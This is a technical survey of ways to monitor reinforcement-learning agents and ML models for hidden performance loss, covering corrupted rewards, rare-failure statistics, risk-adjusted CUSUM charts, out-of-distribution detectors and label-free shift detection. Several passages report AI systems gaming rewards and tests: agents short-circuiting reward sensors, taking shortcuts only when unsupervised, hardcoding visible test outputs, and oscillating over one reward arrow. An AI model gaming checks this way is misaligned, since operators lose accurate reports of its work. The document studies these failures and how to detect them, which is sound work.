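Even when a reward expresses the right goal, the operator can observe the wrong value. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and from then on observes the maximum reward. In the paper's notation, the observed reward in state s is C_s(r), where r is the true reward and C_s is the corruption in that state.

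In one experiment, an agent used Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, on a small grid. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, and a faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The agent settled on the faulty tile. After a million steps, its average observed reward was 0.923 and its average true reward was 0.0085.

Neither an agent nor a monitor can detect corrupted rewards from the observed rewards alone. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If we replace every true reward r with 1 − r and change the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same, the agent and the monitor receive identical data, but any policy that did well under the original rewards now does badly.

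The remedy is to measure the same reward in more than one way. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known not to be corrupt or from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, the majority must be right. The delivery robot's operator could likewise combine a door sensor, a photograph and the customer's confirmation. If at most one of them can be wrong, any two that agree are correct. This fails if a single cause, such as a wrong address in the order, misleads two of them.

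### Language models that pass their tests

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) measures the same divergence in recent language models, using small grid tasks converted to text. In one task, the agent can take a shortcut that carries a penalty, but it sees the penalty only when a supervisor is present. A hidden score applies the penalty every time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, so an operator who saw only the observed reward would have overestimated performance by a factor of about two. The prompt did not describe the goal or forbid the shortcut, so the result does not show that the model knowingly broke a rule.

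*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. Agents running models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts worked separately but not together. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

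Collecting more rewards of the same kind does not solve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a checking program that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The program's output does not depend on which accepted answers are wrong, so an alarm that uses only the training record does no better than chance, just as when rewards are completely hidden.

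In the main language-model experiment, a small model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the grading program checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the model, 95.2% of its answers were correct.

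An operator who only wants to know whether the checking program is reliable needs far fewer audits. If one accepted answer in ten is wrong, 29 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Language models may do some of the auditing. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming problems, found them highly effective as judges. It also found cheating in programs that failed the visible tests, so an operator who wants to find every case of cheating would also need to audit failed programs.

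### Failures too rare to move the average

Suppose a fault makes a robot fail badly in one episode out of 1,000, and each failure costs 100 points. The expected return falls by only 0.1. If returns have a standard deviation of 50 and the operator knows the normal average exactly, a 5% test with 80% power needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 50 / 0.1)² ≈ 1.5 million episodes

where 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. At 40 trips a day, this would take more than a century.

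Counting the failures directly is much faster. The chance of seeing none in n episodes is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% after about 3,000 episodes, or 75 days.

A single failure is convincing evidence only if a healthy robot almost never fails in this way. If a healthy robot does so once in 10,000 episodes, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The operator could instead wait for a second failure before raising the alarm, which reduces the chance of a false alarm over 3,000 episodes to about 4% and still detects a tenfold rise in the failure rate 80% of the time. Smaller relative increases take longer to detect. If the normal rate were one in 1,000 and it doubled, the operator would need about 9,000 episodes to achieve similar error rates.

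Waiting for two severe failures may be unacceptable if they injure people. Hospitals have a similar problem with rare complications. *Monitoring of process and risk-adjusted medical outcomes using a multi-stage MEWMA chart* (2020) describes the usual ratio of observed to expected outcomes as slow to detect small shifts and unsuitable for rare events. It proposes monitoring the stages of a procedure as well as its final outcome. Similarly, a robot's operator could count emergency stops. If emergency stops are 50 times as common as collisions and rise in the same proportion, the two-event rule needs 60 trips instead of 3,000. But a fault in the obstacle sensor could cause collisions without emergency stops, so the operator should keep counting collisions too.

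### A changed mix of tasks

An agent's average success rate depends on its skill and on how many of its tasks are difficult. In the following example, the company first sends the robot to more difficult addresses and later to easier ones:

| Period | Easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Harder mix | 50% | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
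| Easier mix, worse robot | 90% | 90% | 50% | 86% |

Between the first two periods, the average falls by 10.5 points although the robot performs as well as before. A test at the 5% significance level on 100 trips would raise an alarm about 90% of the time. Between the second and third periods, the robot gets worse at both kinds of task, but its average rises by 8.5 points.

Surgeons' results depend on their patients in the same way. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* warns that a standard CUSUM chart may signal when the patients have changed but the surgery has not. The remedy is to compare each result with the result expected for that case. If the robot makes 100 trips in the third period, the expected number of successes at its old rates is 90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.60 = 91.5. The actual number averages 86, which is 5.5 lower, or about 2.1 standard deviations. A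 shortfall at least that large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. For the healthy robot in the second period, the expected shortfall is zero.

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe a plot of observed minus expected results as simple enough for surgeons without statistical training. A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart, which Stefan Steiner and colleagues developed, also provides an alarm. If the operator wants to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, the score starts at zero and changes after each case:

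Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ), where Wₜ = ln(2/(1 + pₜ)) after a failure and −ln(1 + pₜ) after a success

Here pₜ is the normal probability of failure for that case. A failure adds 0.64 on an easy task (pₜ = 0.05) but only 0.36 on a hard one (pₜ = 0.40), because failing a hard task is less surprising. In simulations in *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016), this chart detected changes in the rate of adverse events better than a widely used display of each surgeon's running total.

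The adjustment requires the operator to classify each task before seeing the result, and to have reference data for every class. There is no expected success rate for a type of address that the robot has never visited. The alarm threshold also depends on the mix of tasks, since results on hard tasks vary more. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* shows how to simulate the effect of changes in the mix on the number of false alarms.

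### Results that arrive a month later

Late rewards can delay detection by much more than a few days. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), a guide to software for monitoring hospitals, includes a chart that follows each patient for 30 days. A patient counts as a success or failure depending on what happens in that time, so the chart cannot fully reflect a new fault for a month. A more powerful test could shorten only the wait after that month.

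Some failures become known early, however, and a chart that works in continuous time can use each one when it occurs. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) develops such a chart for survival data. The chart compares the number of failures so far with the number expected given how long each case has been observed.

Suppose customers normally report damage to 3% of parcels, at times spread evenly over the 30 days after delivery. With 40 deliveries a day, the operator receives an average of 1.2 complaints a day. A fault then raises the damage rate to 9%. In the first 15 days after the fault begins, the faulty robot would receive about 27 complaints, compared with about 18 for a healthy one. A healthy robot would receive 27 or more only about 3% of the time, so the operator could have useful evidence two weeks before the first 30-day result. This calculation assumes that customers still complain as promptly as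 before. A simpler complaint form, for example, could increase early complaints without any increase in damage.

### A reference that was too flattering

Luck can inflate the winning policy's score enough to make the comparison misleading. Suppose developers save 20 equally good versions, each with a true average return of 80, and test each on 25 trips. Each result has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 83.7 on average. If the operator uses 83.7 as the reference, the usual 25-trip test will raise an alarm on a healthy robot about 59% of the time.

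New episodes recorded after the choice remove this error, but they do not help if the chosen policy exploits a flaw in the reward. One agent in Zhao and colleagues' experiments had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. An early version was a real compiler and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program chose it for its higher visible score. Rerunning the visible tests would not reveal the problem, because the later version would pass 97% of them again.

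*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect when a program uses a proxy reward to pick the best of several outputs. In some cases, the true reward fell as soon as the program had more than one output to choose from. Developers can guard against this by selecting outputs with one set of tests and recording the reference with another set that measures the goal more directly.

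Rewards from a simulator can be too high or too low. If the delivery robot averages 80 in the simulator but 76 on real pavements, the 25-trip test will raise an alarm about 64% of the time from the first day. If the robot averages 75 in the simulator but 80 on real pavements, it can lose 5 points and still match its reference.

The operator can avoid both errors by recording the reference during an initial period of supervised deployment. The example in the hospital software guide sets its target this way, using patients from the first year of the study. But a fault present during that period becomes part of the reference, so somebody should check the first results against an independent standard.

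### A policy that keeps learning

Comparing rewards with those from the start of deployment can miss a later drop in performance if the policy improved in between. If the delivery robot's average return rises from 60 to 80 and a worn wheel then lowers it to 70, the robot still looks better than it did at the start.

Medicine has charts for monitoring trainees, whose results, like the robot's, should improve. *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics* (2025) describes one, LC-CUSUM, which defines adequate performance, inadequate performance and an acceptable deviation, and tests after every result. Once the robot has reached an adequate level, such as 80, the operator can use that level as the target of an ordinary CUSUM chart. The chart would then show the worn wheel as a loss of 10 points.

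Comparing returns with a fixed target doesn't show whether a decline comes from a bad update or a change in the environment. To find out, the company could let a frozen copy of an earlier policy make one trip in ten. If the frozen copy's returns fall too, the environment has probably changed, but if only the learning policy declines, the updates are the more likely cause. With 40 trips a day, the frozen copy would take about six days to complete 25 trips, and the company would have to use a somewhat worse policy on those trips.

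Neither method helps if learning increases the measured reward without improving the work. Çağatan and Zhao trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on a boat race in which arrows give a reward and a hidden score measures progress around the track. The two largest models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50. None of the models had shown this kind of gap before training. An operator therefore needs to repeat the independent audits as a policy learns, because a reward that was reliable for an early version may not be for a later one.

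### A decline hidden by the average

Steiner and Woodall warn that averaging surgical results over a long period can delay the detection of a decline. Averaging can also hide a decline completely. If the robot's expected return falls steadily from 90 to 70 over 100 trips, the average is 80, and a test against a reference of 80 would not detect the fall. A straight line fitted to the same returns would slope downwards by about 0.2 points per trip. With a standard deviation of 10, that slope is nearly six times its standard error, so a test of the slope would almost certainly detect the decline.

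*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) uses three imaginary agents, each with an average return of 10, to show how averages can hide a decline. One agent stays level, another declines slowly, and the third starts with the highest returns and ends with the lowest. The paper recommends comparing agents by their trends, using a forecast for the next 100 episodes and a 99% prediction interval, the range that should contain 99% of future results. One agent counts as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap.

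Their forecasting method, Holt's damped trend, estimates the current level ℓ and the current slope b, and predicts performance h episodes ahead as

ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) b

where φ is usually less than 1, so the predicted trend gradually flattens. If the robot is at 70 and losing 0.2 points per trip, a φ of 0.9 means that the forecast never goes below 68.2. A joint that wears at a constant rate would take the robot past that figure in nine trips. Damping prevents wild extrapolation from a short run of bad luck, but it can make steady wear look less serious than it is.

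When the experimenter controls the start of a change, Fujimoto and colleagues use difference-in-differences. They subtract the control group's change in performance from the change in the affected group:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (control after − control before)

Each change began halfway through a run. If returns then fell by 10 points, the average over the whole run would fall by only 5, but this formula would give the full 10. In one simulation, five agents managed a power system together. Replacing one of them with an untrained agent did more harm than replacing three with agents trained in another group.

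The researchers designed these methods to compare agents under a known or assumed change, and did not test them as alarms with a controlled false alarm rate. The difference-in-differences method also relies on a deterministic simulator, which can repeat a run from the same random seed with and without the change. A delivery company cannot repeat a day's traffic, but it could run an unaffected robot on similar routes as a control. Chance differences between the two robots would add to the uncertainty. For routine monitoring, a CUSUM chart or a test with a short lookback is simpler.

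## 2021 to 2026: watching states, actions and transitions instead of rewards

A monitor without rewards can check whether the agent's environment responds to its actions as it used to. The detector learns from normal episodes what the agent usually observes, scores each new observation by how unusual it is, and raises an alarm when the scores pass a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. By 2026, such detectors could detect many simulated faults within a few steps, but they could also raise alarms for changes that did no harm.

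### What a prediction error can reveal

Many of these detectors monitor transitions, each of which consists of a state, the action the agent chose there, and the next state. Suppose the delivery robot normally moves 1.5 metres in a second at a given speed command, give or take 5 centimetres, and a worn wheel cuts this to 1.3 metres. A program that has learned to predict the normal movement will be wrong by four times its usual error, so the fault shows up within a second.

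The same fault is much harder to find in the returns. A 200-second trip now takes about 231 seconds and earns 3.1 points less. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, a test at the 5% level needs about 65 trips to detect that loss with 80% power. The prediction error is also still available when nobody confirms the deliveries.

### A recurrent network that predicts observations

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, applied this idea to seven simulated tasks, including HalfCheetah, a pole on a cart (CartPole) and a spacecraft that has to land (LunarLander). Their main method works as follows:

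1. Freeze the policy and record 10,000 normal episodes.
2. For each sensor reading, train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, to predict the next value. The network learns a distribution of possible values, so it can draw several different predictions.
3. Train five versions of this model from different starting points.
4. At each step in deployment, draw eight predictions from each version, 40 in all.
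5. Score the step by the average distance between the actual observation oₜ and the predictions ôₜ:

Aₜ = (1/40) Σ |oₜ − ôₜ⁽ⁱ⁾|

6. Feed the scores into a CUSUM chart, which raises an alarm when large errors accumulate.

Danesh and Fern introduced four kinds of sensor fault and four physical changes, such as wind or stronger gravity. They evaluated the scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random step after the fault scores higher than a random normal step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

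The more damaging faults were usually harder to detect. In LunarLander, sensor faults cut the average return from 213.5 to about 147, and the detection AUROC was 1.00. Physical changes cut it to about 104, but the AUROC was only 0.82. Physical changes reduced reward more on average than sensor faults in all seven tasks, and the recurrent model was worse at detecting them in six.

The model could also predict 10 or 20 steps ahead. This helped with a sensor that drifted slowly, because the error had time to grow, but it delayed any alarm by at least that many steps.

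Danesh and Fern acknowledge that false alarms were far too common for practical use. The recurrent model raised them on 7% to 17% of normal steps, depending on the task. At 10%, the delivery robot would have about 20 false alarms in every 200-second trip. The average detection delays of roughly 3 to 7 steps are also less impressive than they look, since an alarm that went off at random on 10% of steps would have an average delay of only about ten steps.

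### Adding the action

This recurrent model predicts from observations alone. In 2023, Haider and colleagues published the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and the action. Each network draws several predictions ŝ, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest of them:

min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝ‖²

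Using the nearest prediction allows for actions that have more than one normal outcome. A wheel on wet leaves, for example, may grip or slip, and neither should set off an alarm.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested PEDM on five physical changes in CartPole. For severe changes, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00, and with a CUSUM rule it raised the alarm within three steps on average. For minor versions of these changes, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.82.

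### Faults that no single step reveals

A smudge on a camera lens causes the same error in image after image. Each error may be no larger than the camera's usual noise, so a model that checks one transition at a time has little to detect. Nasvytis and colleagues imitated this by keeping the size of the noise constant and changing only its correlation over time. In their simplest test, where the signal was only noise, PEDM did no better than guessing.

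Their own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten observations together. For each sensor reading, it calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual each reading's statistics are. This algorithm splits normal data at random values until each point is alone. An unusual point takes fewer splits to isolate, so it gets a higher score. DEXTER averages the scores over all the readings.

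DEXTER's AUROC on the noise signal was 0.89 when each value depended on the one before, and 0.83 when each value depended on the one two steps earlier. It also did best in 28 of 30 tests that added such noise to the observations or states of control tasks. But its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.71 for the severe changes in CartPole. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

DEXTER+C adds a cumulative rule. If Aₜ is the current score and Ā is the average score in normal episodes, the running total is

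Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

and the alarm goes off when Sₜ passes a threshold that only 1% of normal episodes should reach. It detected the two kinds of correlated noise after about 20 and 28 steps, while PEDM with a similar rule failed to detect either within 200.

However, the published procedure chooses its threshold using a total that can go below zero, and then resets negative totals to zero in deployment. Resetting makes the total reach the threshold more often, so in long episodes the false alarm rate would be roughly 2% instead of 1%.

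Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the last ten values of a sensor reading. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the rest:

s · exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the others, and s and σ are settings. Training took about two seconds instead of DEXTER's 20 minutes. On noise that was correlated over time, the average AUROC was 5 points higher than DEXTER's when the noise affected observations and 9 points higher when it affected states. PEDM remained much better at detecting most severe physical changes in a robot-arm task.

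Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without measuring correlation. Part of the reason is probably that it uses the average of ten readings. If the noise stays the same size and each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, the standard deviation of that average is about 2.9 times what it would be with independent noise, so unusually high and low averages are much more common.

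### What a guarantee from normal data covers

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, set the threshold with conformal prediction, a method that ranks new data against a normal sample. Their conditional variational autoencoders learn to reconstruct each next state given the current one. The trained networks then reconstruct a fresh set of normal transitions, and the operator picks a cut-off that, say, 1% of the reconstruction errors exceed. A new transition counts as out-of-distribution if every network's error reaches the cut-off.

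A sample of normal transitions can only limit false alarms, although Prashant and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing a true positive rate, the share of abnormal transitions that the detector catches. If a fault leaves the reconstruction errors unchanged, the detector will flag faulty transitions no more often than normal ones. The limit applies to each transition, so a 1% rate could still produce an average of two false alarms per 200-step trip.

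### Which changes detectors could find in 2026

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared eight detectors on nine changes in LunarLander. A detector's scores can rise during a normal episode, for example as the spacecraft nears the ground, which makes the detector look better than it is. The benchmark therefore compares each step after the change with the same time step in a normal episode that had the same random seed. This correction reduced one detector's average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

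The table gives results for the detector with the highest AUROC on each change. The third column is the share of normal steps that would cause false alarms if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the changed steps. The delays use each detector's own threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means no alarm came before the episode ended.

| Change | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay, in steps |
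|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Movements scaled up | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings arriving late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
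| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

A detector with a high AUROC could still be slow to raise an alarm. PEDM was the best detector of scaled-up movements, but it took 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise the alarm because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. A detector that used time-series statistics had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

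The near-perfect results were for changes that did not affect the flight. Mittag and colleagues added the noise, shuffling, dropouts, shifts and delays to recordings of normal flights, in which the spacecraft had already earned its usual reward. Only the stuck engine and the three changes to its movements happened during the flight, and the best AUROC for these was between 0.64 and 0.93. A real sensor fault would also affect the policy's actions, which could make the fault more harmful and perhaps easier to detect.

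These results come from one policy in one task. In November, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten policies per task. Their new detector, ACTI, trains one model to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and action a, and another to work backwards from s′ to s. It compares how probable each model considers the transition:

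iₜ = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a)

The detector then measures how far iₜ is from its normal average μ(t) at that time step, in units of its normal standard deviation σ(t):

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The final score is the average of the last 20 values of zₜ. Comparing each step with its own normal range accounts for the usual rise and fall of prediction errors during an episode.

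ACTI had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. The gap was largest for the weakest changes, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. A version of ACTI without the backward model, using only the forward model, had about the same AUROC and raised alarms two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it over the full method. Averaging over 20 steps helped more than the backward model did, raising the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for changes of medium strength.

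ACTI detected changes after an average of 11 steps, using a threshold that 5% of normal steps exceeded. Random alarms on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps, so much of ACTI's speed comes from tolerating many false alarms. Three of the four changes in the main comparison were also made by editing recordings. Late readings remained difficult to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.73 in LunarLander and 0.72 in the video game Breakout. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, no detector scored above 0.65 on a change that affected movement only after certain actions.

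### Detecting change instead of harm

The expected return of a frozen policy depends on its starting states, its observations, the transitions and the rule that assigns rewards. The detectors described here check the observations or transitions, and at most the parts that the sensors record. To cover part of what this leaves unchecked, Prashant and colleagues assume that each state earns the same reward in deployment as in training.

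In their November study, Mittag and colleagues let the recorded rewards drift and kept everything else the same. Every detector's scores stayed exactly the same, because none of them used rewards. A CUSUM chart that did use rewards detected the drift, with an AUROC that rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the drift grew.

No transition detector could find the loss caused by the tripled control cost in Greenberg and Mannor's pendulum task, or the loss caused by a change in what people want, such as a lower speed limit for pavement robots.

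A change in the mix of tasks, such as more addresses with steep kerbs, can also lower the average return even though each transition looks normal. To detect this, a monitor would have to track how often each kind of situation occurs.

Detectors can also raise false alarms over harmless changes, but the benchmarks provide little evidence of how often this happens. All 56 combinations of task and fault in Danesh and Fern's study lowered the average reward, so the study didn't test whether detectors ignore harmless changes. *OOD-RL-Bench* treats any departure from normal flight as something to detect, regardless of its effect on the return. Farid and colleagues did test a harmless change in their drone experiments, and two standard detectors nearly always raised an alarm over it.

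An alarm can still be a useful prompt to inspect a wheel or score a few trips by hand.

### A comparison with reward monitoring in HalfCheetah

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, argue that monitoring transitions can work better than monitoring rewards even when rewards are available. Their measure, bipredictability, uses entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For a state S, an action A and a next state S′, bipredictability is

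P = I(S,A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

where H is entropy and I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the state and action reduces the uncertainty about the next state. P cannot exceed 0.5. In 21 trained HalfCheetah agents it averaged 0.33, and Hafez and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' responding to what they observe.

A simple example casts doubt on that explanation. Suppose the state and the action are independent, fair coin tosses, and the next state records whether they match. The agent ignores its observations, but P is still 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. This problem matters less for monitoring, because an alarm depends only on whether P differs from the agent's own baseline.

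The monitor tracks P and three related quantities: the uncertainty about the next state given the state and action, the uncertainty about the state and action given the next state, and the difference between the two. It calculates them over windows of 300 steps, starting a new window every 50. Each agent ran for 50 episodes, with a fault from the 15th onwards. The eight faults were three levels of action noise, two levels of observation noise, two strengths of external force, and a 10% increase in gravity. Testing each of the 21 agents with each fault made 168 trials.

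A trial counted as a detection if, in any window after the fault began, any of the four quantities was more than three standard deviations from its normal average. The same rule applied to the average reward. The four quantities together detected 89.3% of the faults, compared with 44.0% for reward. The median delay was 42 windows (about two episodes) for the four quantities and 184 windows (about nine episodes) for reward.

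In this comparison, monitoring the four quantities gives four chances to raise an alarm, while monitoring the reward gives only one. Each quantity alone detected 69% to 73% of the faults, with median delays of 67 to 75 windows. For the ten agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the individual quantities were about as sensitive as the reward, so the advantage came from combining them.

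More chances also mean more false alarms. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure these on separate normal data, but a rough calculation suggests there could be many. A normally distributed quantity is more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. The 36 episodes after the fault contain 120 non-overlapping windows. If these were independent, one quantity would cross the three-standard-deviation threshold at least once in 28% of runs without a fault, and at least one of four independent quantities would do so in 73%. The actual four are related, which lowers the 73%, but the overlapping windows give each quantity extra chances to cross. Some of the 89.3% could therefore be alarms that would have occurred without a fault.

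The delays are not directly comparable either, because the two medians cover different sets of trials. Monitoring reward detected fewer than half of the faults, so its median of 184 windows must leave out the trials in which it raised no alarm.

The reward monitor was also a weak baseline because it applied one threshold to every window. Greenberg and Mannor's weighted test would have been a stronger one, since it accounts for the uneven noise in HalfCheetah rewards. A reward monitor also should not detect every fault in the list. If the simulated cheetah runs as fast as before with 1% noise in its observations, the monitor is correct to raise no alarm.

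The study covers a single simulated environment, and all three authors work at Semarx Research, the company behind the method. The results suggest that transitions contain evidence that a simple reward threshold misses, since even one of the four quantities alone detected many more faults than the threshold did. To show that transitions are better than rewards, a study would need to compare the two monitors at the same measured false alarm rate and separately count the faults that lowered the return.

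### Setting an alarm from normal trips alone

Detectors that learn only from normal operation suit robots because they can be trained without first recording hundreds of crashes. The delivery company could train a detector on some normal trips, record the detector's highest score on each of 99 other normal trips, and raise an alarm whenever a later trip's highest score exceeds the 95th of these 99 scores in ascending order. If a new trip is as normal as those 99 and the trips are independent, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the false alarm probability is 5% per trip.

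At 40 trips a day, that still means two false alarms daily. To get down to one every 25 days, the company would need to collect 999 normal trips, which would take 25 days, and raise an alarm only when a new trip scored higher than all of them.

Normal trips cannot show how many real faults the monitor would catch. The company could find out by causing faults on a closed course, for example by loosening a wheel or adding weight. If the alarm went off on all 20 trips with a loose wheel, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor detects that fault at least 86% of the time. It should also test harmless changes, such as a new parcel colour or a freshly painted kerb, and count how often they set off the alarm.

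## 2024 to 2026: estimating the missing reward, or measuring a small part of it

A detector that monitors transitions can raise the same alarm for a loose wheel as for a harmless change of road surface. To tell whether the agent is performing worse, the operator still needs the reward or a substitute for it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers developed ways to predict missing results, correct the predictions with a few real measurements, and re-test a deployed system on tasks with known answers.

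### A reward computed from states and actions

*Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, proposes a score called the hindsight approximate reward. The score depends only on the agent's states and actions, so an operator can compute it when the real reward is late or missing. It is fed into a Bayesian change detector, which keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change and updates these probabilities after every observation. In simulated control tasks, the detector found a range of changes more effectively than the baseline tests did, whether it tracked the approximate reward or the expected reward.

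Any score of this kind assumes that the same behaviour still earns the same reward. Like the transition detectors, it would therefore miss the tripled control cost in Greenberg and Mannor's pendulum task.

### Learning where a model makes mistakes

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, by Amoukou and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan, concerns prediction models whose correct answers, or labels, arrive too late to be useful, as in credit scoring. A second model predicts the size of the first model's error on each case. The monitor uses these predictions only to separate cases with large errors from the rest, so they can be less accurate.

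This can be easier than predicting the right answer. Suppose the delivery robot does well everywhere except on steep, wet kerbs. A program that has learned to recognise those kerbs can pick out the risky trips, even if it can't predict whether a trip will earn 20 points or 60.

The method works as follows:

1. Train the error predictor on cases with known answers.
2. Take a fresh set of such cases for calibration. Choose one threshold that defines a large true error and another for the predicted error. The monitor will flag every case whose predicted error is above the second threshold.
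3. Try many pairs of thresholds. Discard any pair for which more than 20% of the flagged cases have small true errors, and keep the pair that flags the largest share of the cases with large true errors.
4. In deployment, track the share of flagged cases with a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the operator checks it.
5. Subtract the share of false flags found in calibration, along with margins for uncertainty. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the normal level by more than the tolerance.

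Suppose 12 of every 100 normal trips are bad, and the monitor flags eight of these and two good trips. In deployment, the share of flagged trips rises from 10% to 13%. If false flags still make up no more than 2% of all trips, at least 11% of trips are both flagged and bad.

Amoukou and colleagues offer two tests of that figure. The stricter one compares it with the normal share of bad trips, 12%, and raises no alarm. The other compares it with the normal share of trips that are both flagged and bad, 8%, and would raise an alarm with enough data. The second test is more powerful, and the results below come from it. However, its guarantee covers only flagged bad trips, so it could raise an alarm if bad trips became easier to recognise, even if their total number had not changed.

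### What poor error predictors could detect

Amoukou and colleagues tested the calibration on four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They trained each main model on data that lacked most examples of one group, then simulated deployment by gradually adding that group back.

The error predictors were poor, with R², the share of the variation in errors that a predictor explains, always below 0.3. Even so, the calibration found usable thresholds. In simulated deployment, false flags almost always made up less than 25% of all flags, though they sometimes reached 40%. The monitor flagged about 40% of the cases with large errors when it used the weakest predictors and about 90% when it used the best.

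In a larger experiment with 7,273 simulated shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor, which averaged the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

These figures overstate how well both monitors detect harm, because a shift counted as harmful only if the same monitor raised an alarm when given the true errors. The 83% therefore leaves out any harm the monitor would have missed even with every label. The monitors also had different numbers of harmful shifts to detect, 2,971 for the first and 1,218 for the second.

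A test on US census data defined harmful shifts more directly, as those in which the model's error had actually risen. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on the other states over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average of the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

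They also compared their error predictor with Detectron, which trains a new classifier to agree with the original on old data and disagree with it on new data. If the new classifier succeeds, Detectron raises an alarm. It raised an alarm on 1,493 of 1,700 samples that contained no shift, each with 1,000 cases. With 2,000 cases, some of them shifted, Detectron found 96% of the harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. The error predictor found 40% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. An operator might still prefer Detectron if inspecting a robot is cheap, but probably not if an alarm stops a whole fleet.

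### An assumption that nobody can check in deployment

The guarantee against false alarms depends on one assumption. Averaged over the deployment so far, the share of all cases that are flagged but have small errors must be no higher than in the calibration data.

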